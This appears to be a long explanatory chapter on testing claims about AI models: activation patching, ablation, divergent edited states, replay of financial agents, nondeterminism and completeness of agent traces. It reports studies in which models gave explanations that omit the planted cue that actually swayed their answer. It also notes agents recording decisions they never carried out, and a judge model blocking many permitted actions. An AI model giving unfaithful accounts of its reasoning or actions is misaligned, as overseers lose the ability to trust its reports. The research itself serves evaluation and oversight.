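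The ten-paper audit is better evidence because it drew on the papers' main text. It also found no section dedicated to assumptions, although six of the papers discussed some of their assumptions elsewhere. The audit cannot show how common the problem is, because it covered only ten hand-picked papers and used one coder.

Unstated assumptions can turn out to be false. Lin and Liu give the example of early SAE research, which assumed that an SAE recovers the model's own basic features. Leask and colleagues (2025) later found that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same model. They also found that the larger SAE's features could be split into combinations of features from the smaller one. The set of "basic" features therefore depends partly on the size of the SAE.

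In a pilot audit, Joshi and colleagues looked for claims that are stronger than their evidence. They give the example of calling a circuit a key mediator of a behaviour when the evidence is only that disabling it changed the model's output on the tested prompts.

### Judging an explanation by its usefulness

Some researchers think an explanation is good if it helps people predict or control a model. On this pragmatic view, researchers should measure their progress on such tasks rather than make the true mechanism their goal. Joshi and colleagues cite successes such as concepts extracted from a chess program that helped grandmasters improve, and changes to activations that make a model refuse requests.

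The weaknesses of the other scores also support this view. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse than other SAEs on the traditional scores but much better at keeping concepts separate. A researcher who needed to separate concepts and chose an SAE by explained variance would have picked the wrong one. Practical tests also allow a fair comparison with simpler tools, which beat SAEs on several tasks in *SAEBench*.

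Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one test does not show where else the explanation will be useful. They cite work in which researchers could read a concept from a model's activations with high accuracy, but changing the activations along the direction used to read it did not reliably change the model's behaviour. In other work, disabling a circuit suppressed a behaviour on the test set, but the circuit was unreliable on different kinds of input.

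Suppose the shop uses one feature in its refund model to flag late requests, and the feature catches 95% of them in a test. The feature might carry the result of comparing the dates, or it might respond to apologies, which are common in late requests. If the shop replaces its free-text box with a form, customers will stop apologising, and a feature that responds to apologies will stop working. Testing more of the old requests would not have revealed this problem.

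A pragmatist can answer that the shop should test the feature on requests made through the form, and this is right for any change the shop can foresee. If the feature passes, the shop can use it there without knowing how it works. For unforeseen changes, the shop needs some reason to expect the feature to keep working, and evidence about the mechanism can provide one. To gather that evidence, the shop could start by changing the purchase dates in old requests but not the wording, which would not affect a feature that responds only to apologies.

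## Changing internal activity to test a causal claim

Changing the purchase dates in old requests shows what a feature responds to, but not whether the model uses the feature when it decides on a refund. To test that, a researcher can keep the request the same and change the model's internal activity, usually by activation patching.

### Activation patching, step by step

Suppose a researcher thinks that one layer of the refund model carries the result of comparing the purchase date with the deadline. She can test this as follows:

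1. She writes two requests that are identical except for the purchase date, so that one is valid and the other is late.
2. She chooses a site for the edit, such as the layer's output at the last word of the request.
3. She runs the model on the late request and stores the activity at the site.
4. She runs the model on the valid request, puts the stored activity in place of the activity at the site, and lets the rest of the network continue as usual.
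5. She compares the output with that of an ordinary run on the valid request.
6. She repeats this for many pairs of requests and averages the results.

A common output measure is the margin between the model's raw scores for "approve" and "refuse". If the margin is 4 in the ordinary run and 1 in the patched run, the patch has removed 75% of it:

fractional decrease = 1 − (margin after the patch) / (margin before the patch).

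A value of 0% means no change, and a value above 100% means the model now ranks "refuse" above "approve". Another measure is the flip rate, the share of patches that change the model's answer. A fall from 4 to 1 does not count as a flip, because the model still ranks "approve" higher.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, prefer the fractional decrease because several components often contribute to the same signal, so a patch to one of them can matter without flipping the answer. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, point out that the fraction can be large even when the patch barely changes the output. For example, if there are two possible answers and a patch lowers the probability of the right one from 50.5% to 50.25%, the fractional decrease is about 50%. Also reporting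 the original margin and the flip rate avoids this problem.

Either way, the experiment estimates the average effect of one particular edit on these pairs of requests. A different replacement at the same site can have a very different effect.

### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

Suppose one unit has an activity of 11 for valid requests and 9 for late ones, the two kinds are equally common, and the model's margin for "approve" is the unit's activity minus 10. The usual ways of ablating the unit then give these results on a valid request:

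| Edit | Unit's activity | Margin for "approve" | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | +1 | – |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −10 | What if the unit produced nothing? |
| Mean ablation | 10 | 0 | What if the unit stayed at its average level for every request? |
| Resampling from a late request | 9 | −1 | What if the unit behaved as it does for late requests? |
| Resampling from a random request | 11 or 9 | +1 or −1 | What if the unit's activity had nothing to do with this request? |

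Zero ablation has by far the largest effect, but most of it comes from removing the constant 10, which carries no information about the date. The neurons Yavuz studied in questions about capital cities also supplied a nearly constant signal.

Mean ablation keeps the constant and removes the information about the date. But the average may never occur in practice, and in this example no request produces a 10. Resampling uses a value that does occur, but that value may not fit the rest of the network, where other units still carry the information that the request is valid. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, a 2026 paper on misleading edits, cites a finding by Vaidyanathan and colleagues that patching estimates include interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the original and the patched activity. The paper also mentions optimal ablation, which chooses the replacement values that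 distort the model least.

### From an effect to a mechanism

If patching the layer makes the refund model refuse valid requests, the researcher has shown that this edit changes the output. Calling the layer the mechanism requires further assumptions. Lin and Liu, whose audit found no paper with a section devoted to such assumptions, name three for activation patching:

- Completeness: the patched parts account for all the causal pathways. This matters for a claim to have found *the* mechanism, since separate groups of neurons can sometimes change the same answer. A claim to have found one contributor doesn't need it.
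- Exclusivity: the patch does not activate a parallel pathway that is inactive in ordinary runs.
- A sufficient measure: the output measure reflects the behaviour in the claim. A higher score for the word "refuse" need not mean that the agent would withhold the payment.

The comparison must meet two more conditions. First, the prompts must differ only in the variable that the claim names. Otherwise, the patch may carry over another difference, such as an apology in one prompt. Second, the effect must depend on what the new activity represents, not just on the disturbance of inserting activity from another run. Patching in activity from a second valid request would help check this.

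A patch with no effect can mislead too, because a backup component may take over when the usual one changes.

### A patch through an inactive pathway

The exclusivity assumption can fail in a surprising way when researchers patch only part of the activity at a site. A feature may be spread over many units, so they often patch along a direction, which is a weighted combination of units, and leave everything else at the site unchanged. If a is the activity in the source run, b is the activity in the run under edit, and v is a direction of length 1, then

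patched activity = b + (v·a − v·b) v.

Take a site with just two units, h₁ and h₂. Valid requests produce the activity (1, 0) and late requests produce (−1, 0). Nothing later in the network depends on h₁, so h₁ is disconnected. The decision would depend on h₂, with negative values favouring "refuse", but h₂ is 0 for every request, so it is dormant. In ordinary runs, then, the site has no influence on whether the model approves a refund. Patching from a late request into a valid one gives:

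| What the patch replaces | Activity afterwards | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ only | (−1, 0) | None |
| h₂ only | (1, 0) | None |
| Both units | (−1, 0) | None |
| The diagonal direction, v = (1, 1)/√2 | (0, −1) | Favours "refuse" |

Along the diagonal, v·a is −1/√2 and v·b is 1/√2. The difference is −√2, and multiplying it by v gives (−1, −1), which the patch adds to (1, 0). The two requests differ along the diagonal only because of h₁, but the patch changes both units. This gives h₂ a value that no request produces, and the output changes as if the site carried the result of the date comparison.

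Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 Small, using the sentences about John and Mary in which one name appears twice and the model must supply the other. Earlier research had found attention heads that signal whether the repeated name comes first or second, and heads in later layers that use this signal to copy the other name. The researchers looked for the signal in two places in layer 8. One was the MLP, which processes the activity at each word separately and seemed to contribute almost nothing to this task. The other was the residual stream, the running total to which every part of the model adds its output.

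At each site they used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the model's answer as intended. They then removed the disconnected part of the direction and patched again. The MLP has 3,072 internal values but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions are disconnected. Nothing in the residual stream is disconnected from everything that follows, so there they removed the part of the direction that three of the name-copying heads don't use.

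| What the patch replaced | MLP: fractional decrease | MLP: flip rate | Residual stream: fractional decrease | Residual stream: flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| All activity at the site | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The residual-stream results are consistent with one another, as expected if the direction carries the signal in ordinary runs. In the MLP, most of the effect vanished without the disconnected part, and replacing all the MLP's activity made the model slightly more confident in the original answer. The team even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

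The same problem affects attempts to locate facts. In a larger GPT-2 model, Makelov and colleagues found directions that changed the model's output for the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, but these directions also stopped working without their disconnected parts. They argue that this explains why editing a layer's weights can change a fact even when the layer doesn't seem to store it.

### Is it really an illusion?

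Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. Wu and colleagues, who include the developers of distributed alignment search, reject the label and argue that the test for it also rejects sound directions. They use a small network from the original paper that takes a number x, produces three internal values (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Makelov and colleagues treat h₃ as the sound direction because it carries x to the output. But patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of 5 both along h₃ and along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂.

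When Wu and colleagues removed the disconnected part of h₃, the output was 1.8, so only 20% of the patch's effect remained. By this test, the sound direction looks illusory.

This calculation leaves the remaining direction shorter than length 1, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1 before patching. Rescaling restores the output to 5, so h₃ passes, although Wu and colleagues say rescaling would strengthen their objection. The diagonal direction then passes too. Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as h₃. Either way, the test cannot identify the sound direction in this network, because the output depends on a single combination of units and every direction reduces to that combination once its disconnected part is removed. Makelov and colleagues note that the labels are artificial here, since rotating the coordinates puts the "illusory" direction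 in the place of the sound one.

The evidence from GPT-2 matters more. Wu and colleagues interpret the 4.2% flip rate in the MLP as a failure to find anything, because GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right. Their own experiment gave similar flip rates, about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. They also object that each direction in the experiment on facts was trained on one pair of facts and not tested on others. Such a direction may only produce one particular answer.

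Both sides' results count against the claim that the MLP carries the name signal. The MLP could still contain two opposite effects that cancel out when all its activity changes. Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely, because the same cancellation would have to occur in nearly every MLP between two parts of a model that exchange a signal. The label "illusion" matters to someone who wants to know how the model normally reaches its answer, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to change that answer.

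### Edited states that no input produces

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats the inactive pathway as one case of a wider problem, which it calls divergence. An edited state is divergent if it lies outside the range of states that ordinary inputs of the intended kind produce. In the two-unit example, an edit meant to make a request look late should produce (−1, 0), so (0, −1) is divergent. Divergence can be harmless, such as when nothing later in the network depends on the part that changed. It is pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, which is inactive for ordinary inputs but affects behaviour after the edit.

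*reward-lens*, a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, tries to detect such states automatically. *reward-lens* (2026) measures how far the patched activity a is from ordinary activity with the Mahalanobis distance,

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)),

where μ is the average of the ordinary activity and Σ describes how it varies. By default, the software flags states with D above 2. It labels a flagged state pernicious if the patch changes the output by at least 10% of the original difference, and harmless otherwise.

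Both rules have problems. Distances grow with the number of dimensions. For activity that follows a bell curve in 768 dimensions, a typical state has a distance of about 28, so a threshold of 2 would flag nearly every state. The formula also treats the average as perfectly normal, although no request in the two-unit example produces the average state, (0, 0). A researcher would also expect a large effect from patching the right mechanism, so the size of the effect cannot show that a hidden pathway caused it.

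Researchers can test detectors properly only if they know which edits are misleading. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* describes giving a real model extra pathways that have no effect on the benchmark prompts. The researchers then know which edits work through an added pathway and can score detectors on how well they identify those edits.

### Does an explanation use the cue that changed the answer?

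Even an edit that stays within the natural range may work for reasons unrelated to the variable in the claim. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Arshia Eftekharizadeh built controls for this problem and used them to test whether a model explaining an answer it has already given reuses the computation behind that answer or makes up a plausible story from the answer alone.

To give the experiment a known cause, Eftekharizadeh took 2,116 multiple-choice questions and added a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This cue raised the share of answers naming that option by 68.3 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 63.8 for Llama-3.2-3B and 65.0 for Qwen3-8B. When asked why they had chosen the option, the models attributed the answer to the cue in only 1.8%, 0.4% and 6.4% of their explanations, respectively.

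A model could use the cue without naming it, so the missing mentions don't show whether the models used it. Eftekharizadeh looked inside the models to find out. In every test, the prompt stated the same wrong answer, X, and asked for an explanation. The cue named either X or another wrong option, X′. The outcome was the shift in the model's prediction for the first word of its explanation, scaled so that 0 means no change from the prediction with the original cue and 1 means a shift as large as the one from changing the cue itself. Eftekharizadeh calls this shift Δ.

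### A control for each kind of evidence

Researchers commonly offer three kinds of evidence that a computation uses a variable. Eftekharizadeh gave each its own control.

Attribution looks for a few components that carry most of the effect. On one set of questions, the top 24 components recovered 2.42 times as much of the cue's effect on the explanation as random components did. Some components matter for producing any fluent text, whatever the cue, so the control compared the top 24 with random components of the same kind from the same layers. On a separate set of questions, the top 24 had to recover at least twice as much of the effect as the random ones, but the ratio was 1.85. The effect also had to be at least twice its spread across questions, but it was 0.57 times the spread.

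Transport patches activity from the model's answer computation into its explanation computation. This moved the prediction by 0.194 when the source run had the original cue and by 0.189 in the control, where the source run had the other cue, so the first shift alone does not show that the explanation uses information about the cue. Half the sum of the two shifts, about 0.19, is the generic effect of patching in any such activity. Half the difference, about −0.003, is the part that depends on the cue. The large generic effect came from an alignment error that put activity from the cue's words onto other words. After Eftekharizadeh corrected the error, the difference between the two sources was −0.0017, with a 95% interval from −0.041 to 0.022.

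A variable is recoverable if a researcher can read it from the model's activity. To find a direction for each pair of options, Eftekharizadeh took the difference between the model's activity with the two cues on the same question, and combined these differences across questions. On questions left out of the fitting, the directions explained the differences with an R² between 0.94 and 0.97. Eftekharizadeh then edited the activity along each direction, either erasing the component by setting it to zero or replacing it with its value under the other cue. These edits correspond to zero ablation and resampling, applied to one direction.

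Two control directions received the same edits. One was a random direction that matched the typical spread of the model's activity. The other came from the same fitting procedure, but with the option labels scrambled. The quantity of interest is

specificity = Δ(I_C) − Δ(I₀),

where I_C is the edit along the cue direction and I₀ is the same edit along a control direction. To pass, the cue direction needed an effect distinguishable from zero, and the control's effect had to be less than half as large, even at the upper end of its 95% interval. (A further requirement, that the control's own effect be small, was met throughout.)

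Attribution and transport failed during development, so only the recovered direction reached the final test, on questions set aside for that purpose. The effects below are percentages of the effect of changing the cue, with 95% intervals. Llama-3.2-1B was a later addition:

| Model | Erasing the cue direction | Replacing along the cue direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.00% (−0.29 to 0.30) | −0.02% (−0.07 to 0.03) |
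| Qwen3-8B | −0.001% (−0.015 to 0.013) | 0.012% (0.001 to 0.022) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28% (0.22 to 0.35) | 0.00% (−0.03 to 0.03) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.06% (−0.13 to 0.01) | 0.047% (0.020 to 0.075) |

All the effects are tiny, and at least 96% of the comparisons showed no change in the explanation that the model actually wrote.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the cue direction had an R² of 0.95 and the largest effect in the study. Its effect clearly exceeded that of the random direction in all three repetitions of the controls, but the direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect with edits of about the same size. A researcher who used only the random direction as a control could have concluded that the explanation uses the cue.

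This control may be too strict, though. The scrambled direction still mixes real differences between cues, so it may contain some of the information it is supposed to lack. The cue direction also outperformed it by a margin distinguishable from zero in two of the three repetitions. There may therefore be a small effect specific to the cue, but most of the measured effect is not good evidence for one.

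### One model passes, with larger edits

Llama-3.2-1B met the criterion because replacing activity along its cue direction had a larger effect than replacing it along either control direction in all three repetitions. However, the repetitions changed only the controls, so they are not three independent measurements of the cue's effect.

The edits also differed in size. All the directions had length 1, but a replacement moves the activity by however much the two cues differ along the direction. The cue direction was fitted to that difference, so edits along it were the largest, roughly three times as large as those along the scrambled direction and twelve times as large as those along the random one.

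A rough calculation suggests that edit size may not fully explain why the scrambled direction had less effect than the cue direction. The edits along the scrambled direction were about 37% as large as those along the cue direction. If effects grew in proportion to edit size, the scrambled direction should have produced about 37% of the cue direction's effect, but it produced only 16% to 23%. Eftekharizadeh did not check this by running the experiment with edits of equal size.

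Even if the edits had been equal, the result could have had another explanation. The stated answer was always X, so changing the cue from X to X′ also changed whether the expert agreed with that answer. The model may have responded to the disagreement rather than to the option the expert named.

### Why a failed control does not show absence

Because a control failed, Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the study has not shown that the tested pathway uses the cue. The study edited one direction at one word in one layer, so the explanation could still depend on the cue through another direction, several words together, or a pattern that no single direction captures.

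Changing the cue while keeping the answer fixed changed the model's prediction for the first word of the explanation, so the explanation's computation does respond to the cue in some way. The model could have used the cue's text directly, since it was still in the prompt. We don't know whether the explanation also reuses the activity that helped produce the answer.

Experiments by Wu and colleagues show that a narrow test can miss a signal. Patching along a direction trained on any single attention head in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small never flipped the answer, but patching along one trained on the combined output of that layer's heads flipped it about 48% of the time. The signal was spread across the heads, so someone who tested them only one at a time could have wrongly concluded that it wasn't there.

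A negative result can still set an upper limit on the effect of the tested edit, though not on the effects of other edits. For Qwen3-1.7B, the interval rules out that erasing the cue direction has more than about 0.3% of the effect of changing the cue.

### Designing a better test

A researcher who wants to show that the refund model uses a date-comparison feature should plan for these problems before patching anything:

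- Fix the site in advance. Choosing the layer where the edit works best, and then reporting that it works there, makes a lucky result look like a finding. Choosing the layer where the feature is easiest to read avoids this but has its own cost, since it favours early layers close to the relevant words, which may not be where the model uses the information. Evidence from an earlier circuit study would be a better guide.
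- Use a matched null, a control edit that goes through the same procedure without the information under test. For the refund model, this could be a direction fitted after shuffling the labels "valid" and "late". A random direction is a useful addition but not a substitute. If the edit covers only a direction, the researcher should also replace all the activity at the site, to check for an inactive pathway.
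- Measure the size of every edit. If the real edits are larger than the control edits, she should repeat the test with equal sizes, and check that the edited states resemble states that real requests produce.
- Run the final test once, on new requests with different wording. In a preliminary round with Llama-3.2-1B, erasing the cue direction had an effect of 0.18%, with an interval that excluded zero. On the questions set aside for the final test, the estimate was −0.06%, and the interval included zero.

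## Repeated runs and incomplete records

Few companies that deploy an agent can edit its internal activity, but all of them can give it the same task again. Suppose the refund agent handles one ticket three times, each with a fresh copy of the database, and decides on $64 every time. The matching results show the engineers that the decision is fairly stable under those conditions, but not whether it is right, because an agent that copies from a leftover answer file may repeat itself just as reliably. The results also don't show whether the agent confirmed the customer's identity in every run.

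In this section, replay means running a task again and comparing the records of the runs.

### Agreement on decisions and on paths

Khatchadourian (2026), in *DFAH-Bench*, measured how often financial agents repeat their decisions and how often they repeat the steps behind them. For each case, the method finds the most common decision and the most common path, which is the ordered list of tool calls. If a case has N runs, and run r has decision d_r and path t_r, then

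decision agreement = max_y Σ_r 1[d_r = y] / N

path agreement = max_t Σ_r 1[t_r = t] / N,

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it isn't. Each formula gives the share of runs that match the most common result.

In one case, an agent built on Gemini 2.0 Flash had to deal with a faulty data record:

| Run | Tools called, in order | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Earlier fixes, reference data, escalation to a human | Escalate |
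| 2 | Reference data, earlier fixes | Escalate |
| 3 | Earlier fixes, reference data | Escalate |

The three decisions match, so decision agreement is 1. No two paths match, so path agreement is 1/3, the lowest value possible with three runs.

### Three runs each of two recent models

On July 23, 2026, Khatchadourian ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times each on 100 synthetic cases. In half the cases, the agent had to dismiss, investigate or escalate an alert about a transaction. In the other half, it had to fix, escalate or quarantine a faulty data record. Ten of the 600 runs left an invalid record, each in a different group of three runs. Following the study's rules, Khatchadourian excluded all ten groups, which left 570 runs in 190 groups.

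| | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision agreement | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Path agreement, tool names only | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Path agreement, tool names, inputs and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |
| Groups with more than one full path, among those with three matching decisions | 66.7% | 68.9% |

The exclusions left Claude with 44 of the 50 data cases, one fewer than the plan required, so the results are only descriptive.

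Decisions agree more often than paths partly because there are fewer possible decisions. An agent that picked one of three decisions at random would average 63% decision agreement over three runs, while an agent that never took the same path twice would average 33% path agreement. The two percentages therefore can't be compared directly, although 45% path agreement is clearly close to the 33% minimum.

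One of Claude's cases shows why the inputs matter. In all three runs, Claude called the same four tools in the same order and decided to escalate. But in the first run, it searched the earlier fixes with a term that found nothing. In the other two, it used a different term and found an entry on 50 similar cases that had ended in escalation.

It also worded its reason for escalating differently each time, which the full comparison counts as a changed path, so some of the measured variation is trivial. But when Khatchadourian compared only the results that the tools returned, agreement rose only to 54.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 56.9% for Claude. Changes that left those results the same therefore explain only part of the variation.

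Repeated runs do not always vary in this way. In a separate test, every case required the same four lookups. Each of two locally run models made the same decision and followed the same full path in all eight runs of each case, apart from one case the study excluded because of formatting failures.

### What a changed path means

A changed path is a reason to inspect a case, but the reviewer needs the task's rules to decide whether anything went wrong. In the Gemini example, the second and third runs differ only in the order of two lookups, which is probably harmless. The first run also called the tool that passes the case to a human. If the task required that call, two of the three runs produced a decision to escalate but did not carry it out.

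In 627 groups of older runs from the study, the decision was the same in every run, but in 122 of these groups the list of tool names varied. In 17 groups only the order changed, in 58 the agent used the same tools a different number of times, and in 47 it used different tools. Most of those 47 involved a tool for controlling or carrying out an action, but the records don't show whether the task required that tool.

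Conversely, Khatchadourian (2026) found three cases in which an agent called the same tools in the same order every time but reached different decisions. These cases come from *Replayable Financial Agents*, an earlier paper that draws on some of the same records.

The number of runs also affects how consistent an agent looks. Suppose an agent makes one decision 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. The chance that k independent runs all agree is

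0.9^k + 0.1^k,

which is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight. Three runs are also too few to find rare faults. If the refund agent skips the identity check in 5% of its runs, three runs will miss the problem 86% of the time. The engineers would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### Two cases that cancel out

Averages can hide a changed path completely. Qwen 2.5 7B ran 100 cases eight times each, and its average decision agreement and average path agreement were both 99.625%. The difference between the averages was zero because two cases cancelled out:

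| Case | Decision agreement | Path agreement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQ-011 | 8/8 | 7/8 | +0.125 |
| DQ-040 | 7/8 | 8/8 | −0.125 |

In every run of DQ-011, the recorded decision was to fix the data automatically. But in one run the agent stopped after checking the fix and never called the tool that applies it. An average would not show this difference. Khatchadourian recommends also reporting cases like this one, where the decisions match but the paths differ.

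In all eight runs of DQ-040, the agent called the tool that applies the fix, yet the recorded decision was "quarantine" in seven of them. The software that extracted decisions from the model's output recorded "quarantine" whenever it couldn't find a valid decision, and it did not mark these substitutions. Some or all of the seven "quarantine" decisions may therefore be extraction failures.

The same doubt applies to Claude Sonnet 4, an older model whose most common recorded decision was "quarantine" in 49 of the 50 data cases. Its decision agreement on them was 94.7%, but an agent that gave the same answer to every case would score 100%.

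### Why runs differ at fixed settings

The July runs used the providers' default settings. Under these settings, models usually pick each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, so chance probably caused some of the variation. At temperature 0, a model always picks the most probable token, but hosted models can still give different answers to the same prompt.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this mainly to rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, but it gets 0.1 if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost equally probable,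 a tiny change in the totals can reverse their ranking.

The lab gave a Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 runs began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab used software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

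Fixed-order software is slower. In a speed test with a smaller model, the improved version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that this slowdown may be why developers mostly use such methods for debugging and verification. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) warns that variation between batches can be large enough to invalidate a benchmark evaluation that ignores it.

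Repeated runs can also differ for reasons other than batching. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes tests of agents on 80 tasks that required several steps and tools. The models ran locally at temperature 0 and handled one request at a time, so batches could not vary. The tests compared runs with and without prefix caching, in which a server stores its calculations for the start of a prompt and reuses them for later prompts that start with the same text.

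Without caching, repeated runs produced identical tokens in all ten combinations of model and software. With caching, between 36% and 91% of tasks diverged from the uncached run, depending on the combination. When the researchers repeated the cached runs, between 9% and 78% of tasks diverged again. Restoring the cache to its earlier state made the cached runs repeat exactly in the combinations the researchers checked. The output therefore depended on what the server had processed before, which is not part of the request.

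These percentages may not apply to commercial services, which run different software and hardware. In a related test on school mathematics, caching made some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, but overall accuracy did not detectably change, so a benchmark score would not have shown the difference.

Small changes matter more for agents. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that one different token can lead to a different tool call, and its result influences every later step. The paper also notes that fixing the random numbers a model uses cannot keep a web page or a database from changing. To measure how much of the variation comes from the agent, an engineer has to freeze the tools' data as well.

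### Repeating a wrong decision

An agent can be perfectly consistent across runs and still break a rule. In a small bookkeeping test, the model Granite 4.1 3B had to escalate any difference of 1,000 cents or more. Given a difference of 2,000 cents, it chose to investigate instead of escalating in all three runs, and its decision agreement and path agreement were both 1.

Khatchadourian examined this problem more systematically with two judges, models that decide whether a banking agent may carry out an action. One, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, is a language model that writes out its decision. The other, Jev, picks from a fixed list of options and gives a probability for each. Both had to allow the action, block it or send it for review because evidence was missing.

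The test had 36 scenarios, each in three versions. In one scenario, a bank stopped accepting referrals after September 15. The right decision was to allow a referral on September 13, block one on September 17, and ask for a review if the current date was unavailable. Each judge saw every version three times.

| | DeepSeek | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between repeated decisions | 93.1% | 98.7% |
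| Decisions that match the rule | 82.6% | 54.5% |
| Versions with the wrong decision all three times | 9 | 46 |
| Permitted actions blocked | 0 of 106 | 40 of 107 |
| Forbidden actions allowed | 2 of 103 | 0 of 106 |
| Actions allowed despite missing evidence | 6 of 107 | 36 of 108 |

Jev was more consistent but matched the rules much less often. Some mismatches have little effect, because blocking an action and sending it for review both stop it for the moment. If we count only whether a judge was right to allow or stop the action, DeepSeek was right 97% of the time and Jev 76%. The right answers come from rules the study set in advance, and no independent expert has checked them.

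The two judges were also used in a simulated bank. In the main comparison, each system had 270 runs. The system without a judge completed 121 tasks, with 10 outcomes unknown. The system with DeepSeek completed 81 and the one with Jev completed 70, each with 7 unknown. Even if all the unknown runs with Jev had succeeded, its total would be 77, still below DeepSeek's 81. DeepSeek's total could be at most 88, still below 121, so the order of the three systems is certain for these runs. But the 47 unknown outcomes among all 1,080 runs, which include two smaller comparisons, ruled out the planned significance tests.

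The totals don't show which system was safest, since a judge can lower the number of completed tasks by rightly blocking an action. They also don't isolate the effect of the judge's decisions, because adding a judge came with a limit on input length and a rule that ended a run after three refusals. DeepSeek's system ended 71 runs under this rule, and in 67 of them every refusal happened because the input was too long to reach the judge.

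### Deleting calls from every record

Comparing paths is useful only if the records contain what the agents did. To test the effect of incomplete records, Khatchadourian ran two small local models three times on each of eight invented bookkeeping cases. Across these 48 runs, each model made the same decision and followed exactly the same full path every time it repeated a case. Khatchadourian then compared each original record with two damaged copies, one without its first tool call and one without any tool calls.

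The damaged records still had to agree perfectly, because removing the same calls from identical records leaves identical records. The test shows that agreement can't detect a loss that affects every run in the same way. It doesn't measure how often real records lose calls.

Other checks did better:

| Check | Intact records flagged | Records without the first call flagged | Records without any calls flagged |
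|---|---|---|---|
| Do the runs agree? | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Is the format valid? | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Are the required tools present? | 0 of 48 | 24 of 48 | 24 of 48 |
| Does the record match a second record of completed calls? | 0 of 48 | 48 of 48 | 48 of 48 |

The check for required tools missed half the damaged records because half the cases gave all the numbers in the prompt and required no tools. The part of the harness that carries out tool calls produced the second record. It logged each call on completion, before the harness assembled the trace, so the second record still contained the deleted calls.

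However, both records came from the same process and the same tool software, so a fault that removed a call from both would go unnoticed. For the refund agent, the payment company's list of transactions would be more independent. If the trace contains one payment of $64 and the payment company lists two, the trace is incomplete. Khatchadourian has not yet tested a separately observed record like this.

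An empty path is also ambiguous, because either the agent used no tools or the harness failed to record its tool calls. One Granite model in Khatchadourian's earlier paper used no tools in 400 runs, so it had perfect path agreement. The paper lists it separately because its score doesn't show that the model can repeat a sequence of tool calls.

### What a trace must contain

A complete list of tool calls may still not be enough to reconstruct a decision. Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, proposes a list of what a trace must contain for each kind of question. Applied to the $64 refund, part of the list looks like this:

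| Question | What the trace must contain |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Each tool call, its inputs, its result or error, and the change it made |
| Was the agent allowed to pay? | The requested payment, the decision to allow it, the rule behind that decision, and the person or system that gave the authority |
| Which refund policy applied? | The version of the policy, the other conditions in force, and a link to the time of the decision |
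| Who was responsible? | The agent and step that made the decision, and any earlier delegation or human approval |

The score for each question is the share of required items that the trace contains and links to the decision:

score = (required items present and linked) / (all required items).

The overall score is the lowest score among the questions that matter for the claim. Suppose the trace contains everything about the agent's actions but nothing about the policy. The two scores average 50%, but nobody can use the trace to decide whether the refund followed the policy. The overall score is therefore 0, and the verdict is "insufficient evidence", which leaves open whether the agent did anything wrong. A high score shows only that the trace contains what a reviewer needs to examine the decision, not that the decision was right.

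Running the decision again under changed conditions requires more. The trace must identify the exact version of the model and contain its full input, its sampling settings, the permissions and policy in force, what any monitor saw, and enough information to recreate the tools and their data. (Whether anyone can safely execute the recorded actions again is a separate question.)

Solozobov tested a simpler scoring program, with 12 checks, on four existing traces, which scored between 0.458 and 0.833. Again, the total score did not show a difference that matters to a reviewer. Two traces from public datasets both scored 0.458, but one did not identify what had graded the run and the other lacked a full record of messages and tool calls.

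None of the four traces met the requirements for a rerun under changed conditions, partly because the program never gave full marks on one of the relevant checks, whatever the trace contained. A more informative finding is that none of the three traces from real runs identified the exact model version. Four traces are too few to show how common such gaps are, and the list of required items reflects one researcher's judgement.

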